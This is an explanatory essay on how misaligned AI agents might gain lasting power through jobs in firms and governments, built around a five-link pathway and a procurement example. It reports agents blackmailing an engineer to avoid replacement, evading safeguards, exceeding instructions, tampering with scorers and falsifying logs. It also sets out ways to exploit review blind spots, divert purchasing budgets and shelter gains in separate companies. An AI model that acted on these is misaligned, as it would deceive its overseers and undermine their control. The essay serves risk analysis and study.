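# How misaligned AI agents could gain power through positions inside firms and governments

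## What is the hybrid pathway, and how does it differ from the agentic and institutional models?

An AI agent is a software system that takes an objective, plans how to achieve it and carries out the plan with little human direction, often through the same email accounts, databases and payment systems that employees use. Firms and public bodies are giving these agents more and more of their work, and researchers are studying how people could lose control of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control either impossible or extremely costly to regain, and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

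Accounts of how humans could lose power to AI mostly follow two models. In the agentic model, this happens because particular AI systems seek power to achieve their goals. In the institutional model, people lose influence because firms and states automate until they no longer depend on them, even if no AI system seeks power. The hybrid pathway combines the two models. A misaligned agent gains money, property or authority by using a role, a company or a legal form that institutions provide. The agent starts from a foothold, meaning a position in an institution that gives it continuing access to resources or decisions.

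### Misaligned goals and the pull of resources

A misaligned agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal its developers and users did not intend. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that some philosophers define misalignment by an agent's goals and others by its behaviour. If having an undesirable goal is enough, a system that valued human green-tea drinking slightly too highly would count as misaligned. We therefore learn little about how dangerous an agent is from knowing only that it is misaligned, because the danger depends on what its goal leads it to do.

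Training can produce such goals by accident. Developers often reward a system for a proxy that differs from what they want. In one experiment that Thorstad cites, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys hoarded the keys and ignored the chests once keys were plentiful.

The usual explanation for why an agent with an odd goal would seek money or authority is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things help with nearly any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes this idea precise. It represents an agent's final goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and assumes the agent always picks the option with the highest expected number. The utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that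 favours no outcome over another and rules out no function. An instrumental goal is convergent if an agent with goals drawn this way is more likely than not to have reason to pursue it. Tarsney shows that power is convergent under several definitions of power, though to different degrees. The intuition is that an agent with more options is more likely to have a good one among them, whatever "good" means for that agent.

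The result has an important limit when applied to institutions, because often no definition of power can be used to rank an agent's options unless we already know its final goals. Tarsney finds the theory more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that buys diesel for a haulage company has no such chance. Whether a slightly larger budget is worth the risk of discovery depends on the agent's particular goal and the odds, which can't be determined from the general theorem.

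Simple systems do show a version of the behaviour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hide-and-seek experiment in which agents earned points only for hiding or for finding one another. The hiders learned to lock movable blocks into barriers and the seekers learned to get over them with ramps, although neither side was rewarded for controlling objects. The paper also considers an AI system that manages a company's supply chain. Such a system might acquire resources and keep its options open because that keeps supplies moving, without any human-like desire for power.

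### The agentic model

The best-known version of the agentic model is an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Thorstad sets out in six premises. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful agentic systems, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Building aligned systems will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. This problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power, which will be an existential catastrophe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such threat models, lists deception, programming and long-term planning among the capabilities that could help a misaligned system evade human control.

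Thorstad thinks the argument draws too strong a conclusion from instrumental convergence. Power may well help an agent reach its goal, but it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He observes that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

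He thinks language models may have comparable scruples. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence of how a model would act in a job where nobody asks it about ethics. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

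Thorstad distinguishes between pursuing some power and pursuing all of it. A hybrid pathway requires only the first at the start, so it initially assumes much less than Carlsmith's argument does. An agent that diverts part of a purchasing budget pursues resources only moderately, at a level Thorstad regards as common among people. The stronger claim, that an agent would pursue all power, is needed only to argue that these gains would grow into a threat to more than one firm.

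### The institutional model

The main statement of the institutional model is the 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment", whose conference version is titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Its central claim is that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they could not run without human participation. A firm needs workers, and a state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them represented. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but this mutual need has always supported those deliberate controls.

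AI weakens both. Once a machine does a job better or more cheaply, managers and officials face pressure to remove people from the process, and competitors displace those who refuse. Pressure from other domains makes it harder to fix the problem in any one of them. For example, a legislature might try to protect human incomes while the firms that profit from automation spend their growing wealth on lobbying and influencing public opinion, which leads to more automation and more money for lobbying.

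No AI system in this account has to plot, and the paper argues that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the outcome. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the logical point that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption can cause the loss by itself.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the starting premise. It asks how well today's institutions must serve people to count as "fairly aligned", so that a later decline is possible. If they already serve people badly, the need for human labour was never a very strong safeguard. This objection weakens the paper's account of the past more than its forecast, because losing even a weak safeguard can make things worse.

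### The reply, and the case it leaves open

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay posted online in August 2025, accepts that many of the structural pressures exist but disputes where they lead. If human labour loses its value, wages disappear, but people still own the capital, and the income that used to go to workers will go to those owners. Competition also gives no one a reason to let AI systems own capital, because human owners can compete just as well by having the systems earn as much as possible for them. The likely result is extreme concentration of power among a few people, which is bad but different from all of humanity losing power.

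The essay argues that getting from the one to the other requires AI that fails to serve its owners. The author guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved technical alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. The notes are marked "very rough", and the factor of ten is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it. But commenters on the original paper had raised the same difficulty, asking how shareholders would lose their purchasing power and why honest AI advisers would not warn powerful people in time for them to act.

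One of the paper's authors replied in the comments on the essay that someone can keep ownership on paper while gradually losing control. He gave the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the Crown from about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in what those bodies collected and could spend the proceeds. The revenue is still collected in the King's name, but he now has very little say in it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers quietly and gradually, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after each had tried to overrule Parliament. On that reading, the monarchy's history looks more like a series of takeovers, and the example supports the agentic model at least as well.

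The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. The paper's author used it to describe a system that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that doesn't resolve conflicts among those wants egregiously badly. The paper's author found disempowerment convincing even if AI systems were aligned in this sense, while the essay's author was much less worried about that case. The paper's author also expected AI systems in a ministry or corporation to serve the institution itself, with the people at the top reduced to approving what it does. The essay's author asked why those people would not notice this and change the systems' goals.

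The hybrid pathway is where the agentic and institutional models overlap. A commenter on the essay remarked that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people stayed economically indispensable. The worry is that each role an institution hands to an AI agent removes some of the human cooperation that a misaligned agent would otherwise need. In the discussion of the original paper, a co-author gave a similar reason for studying gradual disempowerment, which is that it raises the risk of an AI takeover.

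The hybrid pathway requires both an AI agent with an unintended goal and an institution that grants the agent a role or a legal form. A purely agentic pathway doesn't need that grant, because the agent could gain power through theft or hacking instead. The institutional process would continue even without an unintended goal. Because the hybrid pathway needs both conditions, it is narrower than either of the other models, and defenders can interrupt it at more points.

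*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* comes close to describing such a case. AI developers are delegating a growing share of their own research and development to agents, and according to the paper, there is a "significant chance" that some developers will eventually hand part of this work to a misaligned agent with permissions like an employee's. As an insider, that agent could plausibly influence the training of more capable successors so that they share its misalignment. The same structure applies outside AI laboratories, in a bank or a haulage firm for example, though an insider there would have access to different resources.

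### Christiano's two-part account

The idea predates these debates. In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a gradual failure and an influence-seeking failure, and he expected the two to interact.

The gradual part concerns measurement. Machine learning is good at optimizing what people can measure over short periods, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, but much less good at improving what those measures stand for. As automated systems take over more decisions, the measures improve, but the reality behind them may not. Christiano contrasted, for example, increasing wealth on paper with increasing effective control over resources. He imagined investors who "own" shares in ever more profitable corporations and try to use the profits to affect the world, while advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

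Training searches over a huge number of possible policies, or ways of turning situations into actions, and keeps those that score well. A policy that sought influence would also score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence, so scores alone cannot distinguish it from a policy that simply does the job. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seekers, but he was worried because a wide variety of goals lead to influence-seeking. However, training changes policies a little at a time, and might settle on roughly the right behaviour before a policy is sophisticated enough to gain from pretending.

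Christiano expected such systems to gain influence at first by being useful and looking innocuous. They would provide services that earn money, or give reasonable policy recommendations so that people consult them more widely. Some would fail visibly. For example, an automated corporation "may just take the money and run". Later, leaders might find that they still have nominal authority over an automated bureaucracy or army but no longer control what it does. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano returned to this idea and compared AI systems to employees. He argued that once people have delegated all the work to a hundred billion of them, people will eventually be unable to reverse the change, because nearly everyone doing anything in the world will be an AI that does not want it reversed.

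He also warned that there is no clear line between a proxy that has broken down and a system that has stopped pursuing the proxy. This makes suspected hybrid cases harder to investigate. A run of strange purchases could come from a badly chosen savings target or from an agent with its own purpose, and the purchase records may look the same in both cases.

The 2019 post doesn't explain who would hold an influence-seeking system's money, under what name, or what would happen to the money after somebody switched the system off. Those are questions of law and economics, and answering them requires a few terms.

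### Owning, controlling and acting for someone else

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans and companies are legal persons, but software is not, so any money an AI agent "has" legally belongs to someone else. When an agent pays a supplier, for example, the money passes from one company to another.

Shareholders own a company without controlling its daily decisions, and they seldom know what it has recently bought. Economists distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A person with formal authority loses some real authority whenever they depend on someone else for information or have no time to check what is being decided. For an AI agent whose goal requires computing power, real authority over a company's cloud account may be almost as useful as owning the computers,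 for as long as that authority lasts.

Law and economics also use the word "agent" in an older sense, to mean someone who acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. Employees, brokers and company directors are all agents in this sense. The principal-agent problem is that the agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does and may have different goals. Institutions have long dealt with this problem in people, using remedies such as audits, bonuses and the threat of dismissal or prison. A misaligned AI agent poses the same problem in a new form, and it is unclear how many of these remedies would work on AI.

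The legal status of software could change. One worry is that companies run by AI systems would supply misaligned agents with resources. *How to Count AIs* (2026) responds that sophisticated agents would still gather resources without such companies, but less visibly.

### The five links

Suppose a logistics firm that runs trucks and warehouses in several countries gives an AI agent the job of buying its fuel, tyres, spare parts and software. Suppose also that training has left the agent with an unintended goal of keeping as many copies of itself running as possible. Copies need computing power, which costs money. For the agent to gain lasting power from the job, five things have to happen, and these are the links of the hybrid pathway: position, discretion, conversion, persistence and expansion.

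Position means that the institution gives the agent a role, which here comes with a login, a budget and permission to place orders. The agent can get this role by performing well, without doing anything improper. On Christiano's argument, an influence-seeking agent would have a strong reason to perform well.

A role gives an agent little power unless the agent also has discretion, meaning that nobody effectively reviews its choices. A firm may require a manager to approve every large order, but if she approves four hundred a day from one-line summaries that the agent writes, the agent has most of the real authority even though she has the formal authority.

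Conversion is the step in which the agent turns its choices into resources that serve its own goal. It might order more cloud computing than the warehouse software needs and run copies of itself on the surplus, or favour a supplier that does it some service in return. Most of the ways a purchasing system can go wrong don't involve conversion, because they waste the firm's money without benefiting the agent, as when it picks an expensive tyre supplier over a cheap one.

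Persistence means that the gains survive the agent's discovery or replacement. If an auditor notices the surplus and closes the cloud account, the copies stop. But if the agent has prepaid a long contract in the name of a separate company, the copies keep running while the firm finds that company and establishes a claim against it. A company with no human members, where the law allows one, might be even harder to hold to account. Even an undetected agent would lose its gains if they were all in the firm's own accounts and the firm switched to a cheaper model from another vendor.

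The last link is expansion, in which the agent uses its gains to obtain further positions. The surviving copies could offer purchasing services to other hauliers at a price that human-run competitors cannot match, and each new client would bring a new budget. Without expansion, the harm is limited to that of ordinary corporate fraud, which can be large but which societies survive. Thorstad's demand for a stronger argument applies most strongly to this link, because showing that an agent wants extra computing power does not show that it would keep seeking positions in more firms. Some positions would also offer much better opportunities for expansion than control of a tyre budget.

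### An illustration in numbers

The pathway needs all five links to hold, so their probabilities multiply. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a misaligned agent is already at work in an institution and each link has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held. The chance that all five hold is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

If 100 institutions each employ such an agent and the outcomes are independent, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.96875¹⁰⁰, or about 4%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 96%, even though each attempt has only about a 3% chance. "Success" here means only that one agent has completed the five links once, which is far short of disempowering humanity.

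The result depends heavily on the inputs. At 30% per link, the chance of success falls to about 0.2% for one institution, and the chance of at least one success among the hundred falls to about 22%. With the other links still at 50%, a check that cut a single link to 5% in every institution would lower the chance of at least one success from 96% to about 27%.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that outcomes at the hundred institutions are independent. If the institutions all run the same model, their agents share the same training and any unintended goal it produced, and a trick that gets past one firm's reviewers will tend to get past another's. Suppose conversion depends entirely on the shared model, so that either every agent can manage it or none can, with equal probability, while the other four links still vary between institutions. The chance of at least one success then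 drops from 96% to about 50%, but when any agents succeed, more of them tend to do so. At the extreme, where all five links depend entirely on the model, the agents succeed at all hundred institutions or at none.

| Assumption about 100 institutions | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes when there is any |
|---|---|---|
| All links independent | 96% | about 3 |
| Conversion shared, other links independent | 50% | about 6 |
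| All five links shared | 3% | 100 |

In each row the average over all possibilities is the same, about three successes per hundred institutions. The rows differ in how those successes cluster, which matters because societies recover far more easily from scattered failures than from simultaneous ones. The central argument of Christiano's post is that the danger becomes acute when society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together. A shared model does give defenders one advantage. If one firm catches its purchasing agent running copies of itself on a surplus cloud account, it has evidence that agents at the other ninety-nine institutions may do the same, though this helps them only if the firm shares it.

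## What could a misaligned agent do with the authority of an ordinary employee?

Few employees can sell a company's buildings or sign its largest contracts, but most can prepare decisions for somebody else to approve, and the person approving often has no way to check them. In one well-known economic model, the logistics firm's manager, who gives four hundred approvals a day, is behaving sensibly, even though she may look careless. The model can also be used to estimate roughly how much power an AI agent would get from a junior post.

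### Why managers approve what they cannot check

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modeled a boss and a subordinate who can carry out one project from a list, or none. The projects look identical until somebody investigates them, and some would be very costly. The boss and the subordinate each have some chance of learning which is which, and each can raise that chance by working harder. When the boss is informed, she chooses the project she likes best. When only the subordinate is informed, he recommends the one he likes best, and she accepts it because choosing blindly could land her with a costly one. In that case he effectively makes the decision, even though she has the right to overrule him.

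The boss's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is her profit from the project she likes best and g(E) is what it costs her to investigate. The term α, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence, is the fraction of B she can expect when the subordinate gets his way. The subordinate effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e.

Suppose the manager has time to examine 20 of the day's 400 orders properly, so that E is 0.05, and the AI agent always does its research, so that e is 1. The agent then decides the other 380 orders, or 95% of them. If α is 0.95, the manager gets about 95% of the profit that perfect knowledge would have brought her, before counting the cost of her time. If α is 0.6, she gets 62%. In both cases she earns more by approving those 380 orders than by refusing them, since trucks without fuel earn nothing.

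The model assumes that α is above zero and that the boss can take its value into account. A firm using an AI agent can only estimate α from past orders. A misaligned agent's goal might agree with the firm's interests on 396 orders a day and conflict with them on four, and the average would look excellent. If the manager checks 20 orders a day at random, she has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of those four on a given day and about an 87% chance within ten working days, though seeing one helps only if she recognises it. If she always checks the 20 largest orders, the agent can keep the four small enough that she never sees them.

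In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, subordinates gain real authority when their boss is overloaded. They also gain it when decisions are urgent, because a boss with an hour to decide cannot investigate much, and when they have several bosses, because each gets only part of the benefit of stepping in. A boss who works with the same subordinate for years may also develop a reputation for leaving small matters alone, which encourages an honest subordinate to show initiative. A misaligned agent could use that reputation to work out which decisions nobody checks.

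The model fits software badly in one respect. A human subordinate investigates less if he expects his boss to overrule him, so the boss has a reason to supervise him less closely. Close supervision need not discourage an AI agent, and a firm could in principle check everything the agent does. But the firm adopted the agent to save its staff time, and checking everything would use up that time.

### Disloyalty without a legal duty

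*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines AI systems using the economics of principals and agents and the law that governs people who act for others. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, which customers to approach or how to market the goods. The agent must make these choices to do the job, and almost any useful task involves some discretion of this kind. Human agents face the same problem, and the law requires them to infer reasonably what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, to ask.

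The law also imposes a duty of loyalty. A human agent may not personally benefit from the principal's deals, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for his own purposes. These rules cover most of what the conversion link involves. A human buyer who ran a private business on the logistics firm's surplus cloud computing would breach this duty, and the firm could sue him.

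An employer could not sue the software, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative statement of American common law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt notes that the *Restatement* limits this view to the present and that legal scholars disagree about it. He uses agency law to analyse the problem and does not claim that courts should apply it to AI agents in its current form.

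The usual remedies may also fail. Kolt doubts that financial rewards would change how an AI agent pursues its goals, and he points out that reviewers may be unable to follow an agent that works much faster than they do or acts in ways they would not expect. It is unclear how anyone would fine or shame software. The duty to tell the principal important facts is also hard to apply, because it covers what the agent knows, and researchers have no settled way of finding out what an AI system knows.

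Kolt is more cautious about motive. Legal writers used to regard disloyalty as a human failing, and he cites Margaret Jane Radin's remark in 2000 that computers "do not embezzle". He thinks the evidence that current AI agents pursue self-interest is limited, though growing. But an agent can fail its user without any goal of its own, because for-profit companies build the most advanced agents and need not make them loyal to the user alone. Hiring a person involves no close parallel, since the logistics firm's human buyer, for example, wasn't designed by a company with interests in the software market.

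### What comes with the job

An AI agent in an office job is given credentials that an outsider would have to steal, so its activity in the firm's systems looks like normal work. Kolt notes that agents can use software tools to search an organisation's private data, or to supply a user's credentials and carry out a financial transaction. If the job also comes with a budget, the agent can commit money without accessing a bank account.

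The agent also acts in the employer's name. A supplier who gets an order from the logistics firm's purchasing address will normally ship the tyres without asking who or what wrote the email. A stranger with the same money might have to pay in advance and prove their identity.

Confidential information can be especially useful to a misaligned agent. By reading the firm's invoices and correspondence, the agent can learn which supplier is close to bankruptcy, what discount a rival received and which manager is hiding an expensive mistake. It can also use the purchasing system to direct other staff. Warehouse staff unload the deliveries listed in the system, and a junior accountant pays an invoice that carries the right approval. The agent doesn't need to persuade them, because following instructions in the system is already part of their job.

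Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel on why such powers are hard to confine. People who hold power on another's behalf can use it for many more purposes than they are allowed to. For example, a firm can give an agent access to a mailbox to schedule deliveries, but the access itself doesn't limit the agent to that purpose.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a set of experiments on how models would behave with this kind of access. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), the researchers gave models control of an email account in simulated corporate environments and put them under pressure. When the pressure was strong enough, leading models chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or keep themselves running.

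The best-known scenario had already appeared in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which reports the developer's tests of the new model. The software developer Willison recounts in *Agentic Misalignment* that emails in the test implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail him by threatening to reveal the affair. The June study extended the research to 16 models, and Anthropic emphasised that the problem was not confined to its own.

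The model needed no hacking skill. It read mail that the company had allowed it to read, and used what it found to threaten an employee. If the threat had worked, the model would have kept its position, so this was an attempt at the persistence link.

An obvious objection is that the researchers contrived the situation. Few real mailboxes contain both news of the model's replacement and compromising facts about the person carrying it out. Such a neat arrangement may lead the model to continue the story in the obvious way or to treat it as fiction. METR, an organisation that assesses the dangers of advanced AI systems, has similar reservations. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June of that year, explains that METR put little weight on synthetic demonstrations of misalignment when it judged how real agents were likely to behave.

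One reply is that these were stress tests, which can be informative even if their conditions never occur in practice, just as engineers learn about a beam by loading it until it breaks. A company that runs agents in thousands of mailboxes will also encounter situations that nobody would have thought to test. The objection therefore rules out using the tests to predict how often office agents will blackmail people, but it is less effective against the narrower finding that models from several developers would misuse an employee's access under some conditions.

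Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that test conditions never perfectly match actual use, and describes an internal model whose misbehaviour the company's existing evaluations had missed. Agents doing real work provide better evidence.

### What agents did at work in 2026

METR examined such agents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR also collected incidents from public documents, the companies and its own tests. It rated each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond the boundaries its user intended, and for deceptiveness, meaning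 what the agent did to avoid detection.

METR found that agents routinely deceived people or overreached on hard tasks, sometimes egregiously, to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The companies had some influence over what METR could publish. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information, and METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant to its conclusions. The law firm Akerman, in a briefing for chief executives, says there is no agreed standard for recognising long-term power-seeking. It also warns that companies which test for such goals and feed the results back into training may teach the next model to hide them.

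In July 2026, OpenAI described a single model in more detail. The company had built it to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in mathematics. During limited internal use, OpenAI set it to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to submit their work to a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent about an hour finding a way past a technical barrier that should have stopped it, where earlier models had given up.

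The incident began as a problem of interpretation, since the model had two conflicting sets of instructions. But the employer's order was specific, the barrier was a strong hint about which instruction OpenAI meant, and an employee who was unsure could have asked. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Stopping the agent did not undo what it had done, although in this case the lasting result was a useful technique that brought the agent no benefit.

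In another case, the same model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to a problem it was working on. When a safeguard blocked the attempt, the model disguised the forbidden step so that the safeguard would not recognise it. It did not hide this from its user, and said in its comments that it was getting round the safeguard. OpenAI concluded that a model working over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system. The manager who examines only the 20 largest orders has a similar blind spot.

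OpenAI suspended access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained it to remember instructions better over long runs and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. It says it saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards missed only incidents it judged to be low in severity. In one of these, the model searched other machines its user was running and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines, for no good reason.

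### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. It was the largest incident of the summer, and early reports treated it as theft. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that the agents took roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and aimed to steal the answers to their tests. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

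Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) revised the account of the motive. In the tests, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate.

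Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Over the following days, they put much of their effort into deceiving or tampering with the scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR judged that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was at most a lesser motive.

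The agents recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway, with at least one exception. The version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong describes an agent that inspected what another agent was doing, called it malicious and took no part.

One agent came to direct many of the others, although OpenAI had never put it in charge of anything. It divided the work into projects and handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. The agents it assigned often passed parts of the work on to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents followed it because it had a plan and knew what the others were doing, much as Aghion and Tirole's well-informed subordinate comes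 to decide for his boss. In a firm where many of the staff are AI agents, the "people who follow instructions" could be other agents, and an agent's real authority could extend well beyond its place on the organisation chart.

The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained false entries, though all the examples it saw were small. The investigators had far more material than they could read, and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

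### Overreach and lasting gains

These cases leave little doubt that AI agents sometimes exceed their authority, even when they know they are doing so. To gain power through a job, an agent must also convert its authority into power and hold on to that power, in pursuit of a goal that outlasts the task. A clerk who breaks into the filing room to meet a deadline has exceeded his authority, but he isn't using his job to gain power.

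None of these cases shows an agent setting aside money, accounts or computing power for a lasting goal. If the agents had fully succeeded, OpenAI's long-running model would have had a published contest entry in one case and a solved problem in the other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had passing scores and knowledge of a scorer that was useful for little except passing the same test. The incident also compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder. Credentials could serve many purposes, but METR found no long-term plan behind the attack.

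In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in a personal capacity that she finds the agents' motives alarming. She had expected each agent to want to pass its own test. Instead, she found agents that risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and projects that continued after the agents that began them had stopped running. She thinks another jump of similar size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to maintain a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. In August 2026, she guessed that the most advanced agents would probably be able to set one up within six months.

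A reader of her essay proposed a simpler explanation, that the systems were trying very hard to complete a task and that communicating and hiding information helped them do it. This fits most of what happened, since the agents shared a problem and a general solution would have helped all of them. It fits the sacrifices less well, because an agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to give it up. Those agents seem to have been pursuing the group's success, a goal that OpenAI never gave them and that could persist after any single member was shut down. That is a step closer to the persistence link, even though the group's purpose was still to pass a test.

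The lack of a clearer case is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed one. METR judged that in early 2026 the agents inside the four AI companies could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The absence of any known large operation at those companies is therefore some evidence that there was none in that period, though one could have gone unnoticed if nobody was investigating. The logistics firm is less likely to investigate, since it probably keeps no record of its purchasing agent's reasoning and has no researchers to read one.

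## How could an agent that does the buying steer money and contracts?

Delegated procurement means letting an AI agent choose suppliers, award contracts or make purchases for an organisation. The logistics firm's agent does all three, so spending the firm's money every day is part of its normal work. Human buyers have often abused the same position. *Guidelines on the adoption and use of tech to combat corruption* (2025), from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), describes public procurement as one of the areas of government most vulnerable to corruption. Auditors have learned from past abuses which of a buyer's choices to watch.

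### A purchase from start to finish

A purchase begins when somebody decides what the organisation needs. The buyer often advises on this, for example by estimating how much computing power the warehouse software will use next year. Auditors look for purchases nobody uses, and for large purchases that a buyer has split into orders small enough to avoid a manager's approval.

The specification then sets out what suppliers must offer. Some requirements describe the goods, such as a rule that tyres must last 100,000 kilometres. Others, such as a rule that the supplier must have run a depot in the same town for ten years, may be included because only one supplier meets them. According to The Albanian Mechanism's blog post *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*, Albanian prosecutors accuse the former leadership of AKSHI, the agency that runs the state's computer systems, of illegally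 setting competition criteria to decide the winners in advance.

A buyer chooses which suppliers to invite, where to advertise and how long to leave the competition open. A corrupt buyer may also arrange for some companies to submit bids that are meant to lose, so that the contest looks real. Tirana Times reports that prosecutors in the AKSHI case accuse three businessmen of sham participation and fictitious invoicing. An AI agent that draws up a shortlist from its own search has much the same discretion as a human buyer, and a supplier it leaves out may never learn about the contract.

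The weights given to price and quality can decide which bid wins. Suppose supplier A offers tyres for €100,000 and gets 70 out of 100 for quality, while supplier B asks €110,000 and gets 90. A common method gives the cheapest bid 100 points for price and the others proportionally less, so B gets about 91. If price counts for 70%, A wins by 91.0 to 90.6. If price counts for 60%, B wins by 90.5 to 88. A buyer who sets the weights after reading the bids can therefore choose the winner without giving anyone a false score. To prevent this, procurement rules usually require buyers to publish the weights beforehand.

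The award is often the stage with the least discretion, because by then only one bid looks reasonable. Public bodies try to guard against this by dividing the decision among different people. OpenUp's *Stage 3*, part of a South African guide to procurement, describes one committee that evaluates bids and another that adjudicates. This separation achieves little if both committees rely on the same agent's summary.

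A supplier can bid low to win a contract, then recover the money through later changes to it, because it no longer faces competitors after the award. Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026) covers an Albanian case involving about €400 million of public contracts. The allegations include rising costs, tailored requirements and favoured bidders, and no court has ruled on them.

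Before the firm pays, somebody has to confirm that the goods arrived and match the order. Fictitious invoices get through when the same person controls both the order and that confirmation, so firms usually divide these jobs to ensure that a dishonest buyer needs an accomplice. Giving every step to one agent saves the most staff time, but the agent could then get a fictitious invoice paid without an accomplice.

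### Favouring a supplier the agent controls or depends on

An agent may make a biased purchase because it deliberately favours a supplier that serves its own goal, because it has an unplanned preference for offers written by AI systems, or because it colludes with other agents. Only the first is a full hybrid pathway, since it is the only one in which the agent uses its discretion to gain resources for an unintended goal.

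The clearest example would be an agent that sends orders to a company it secretly controls. (Whether the law would allow such a company is a separate question.) Suppose the logistics firm spends €50 million a year, and the agent places a tenth of its orders with that company at prices 1% too high. The overpayment is €50,000 a year, which an auditor could easily mistake for ordinary price variation. That money would buy the agent some computing power and would not threaten anyone outside the firm. But the company would also have €5 million a year in sales and a record as a reliable supplier, which would help it win work elsewhere.

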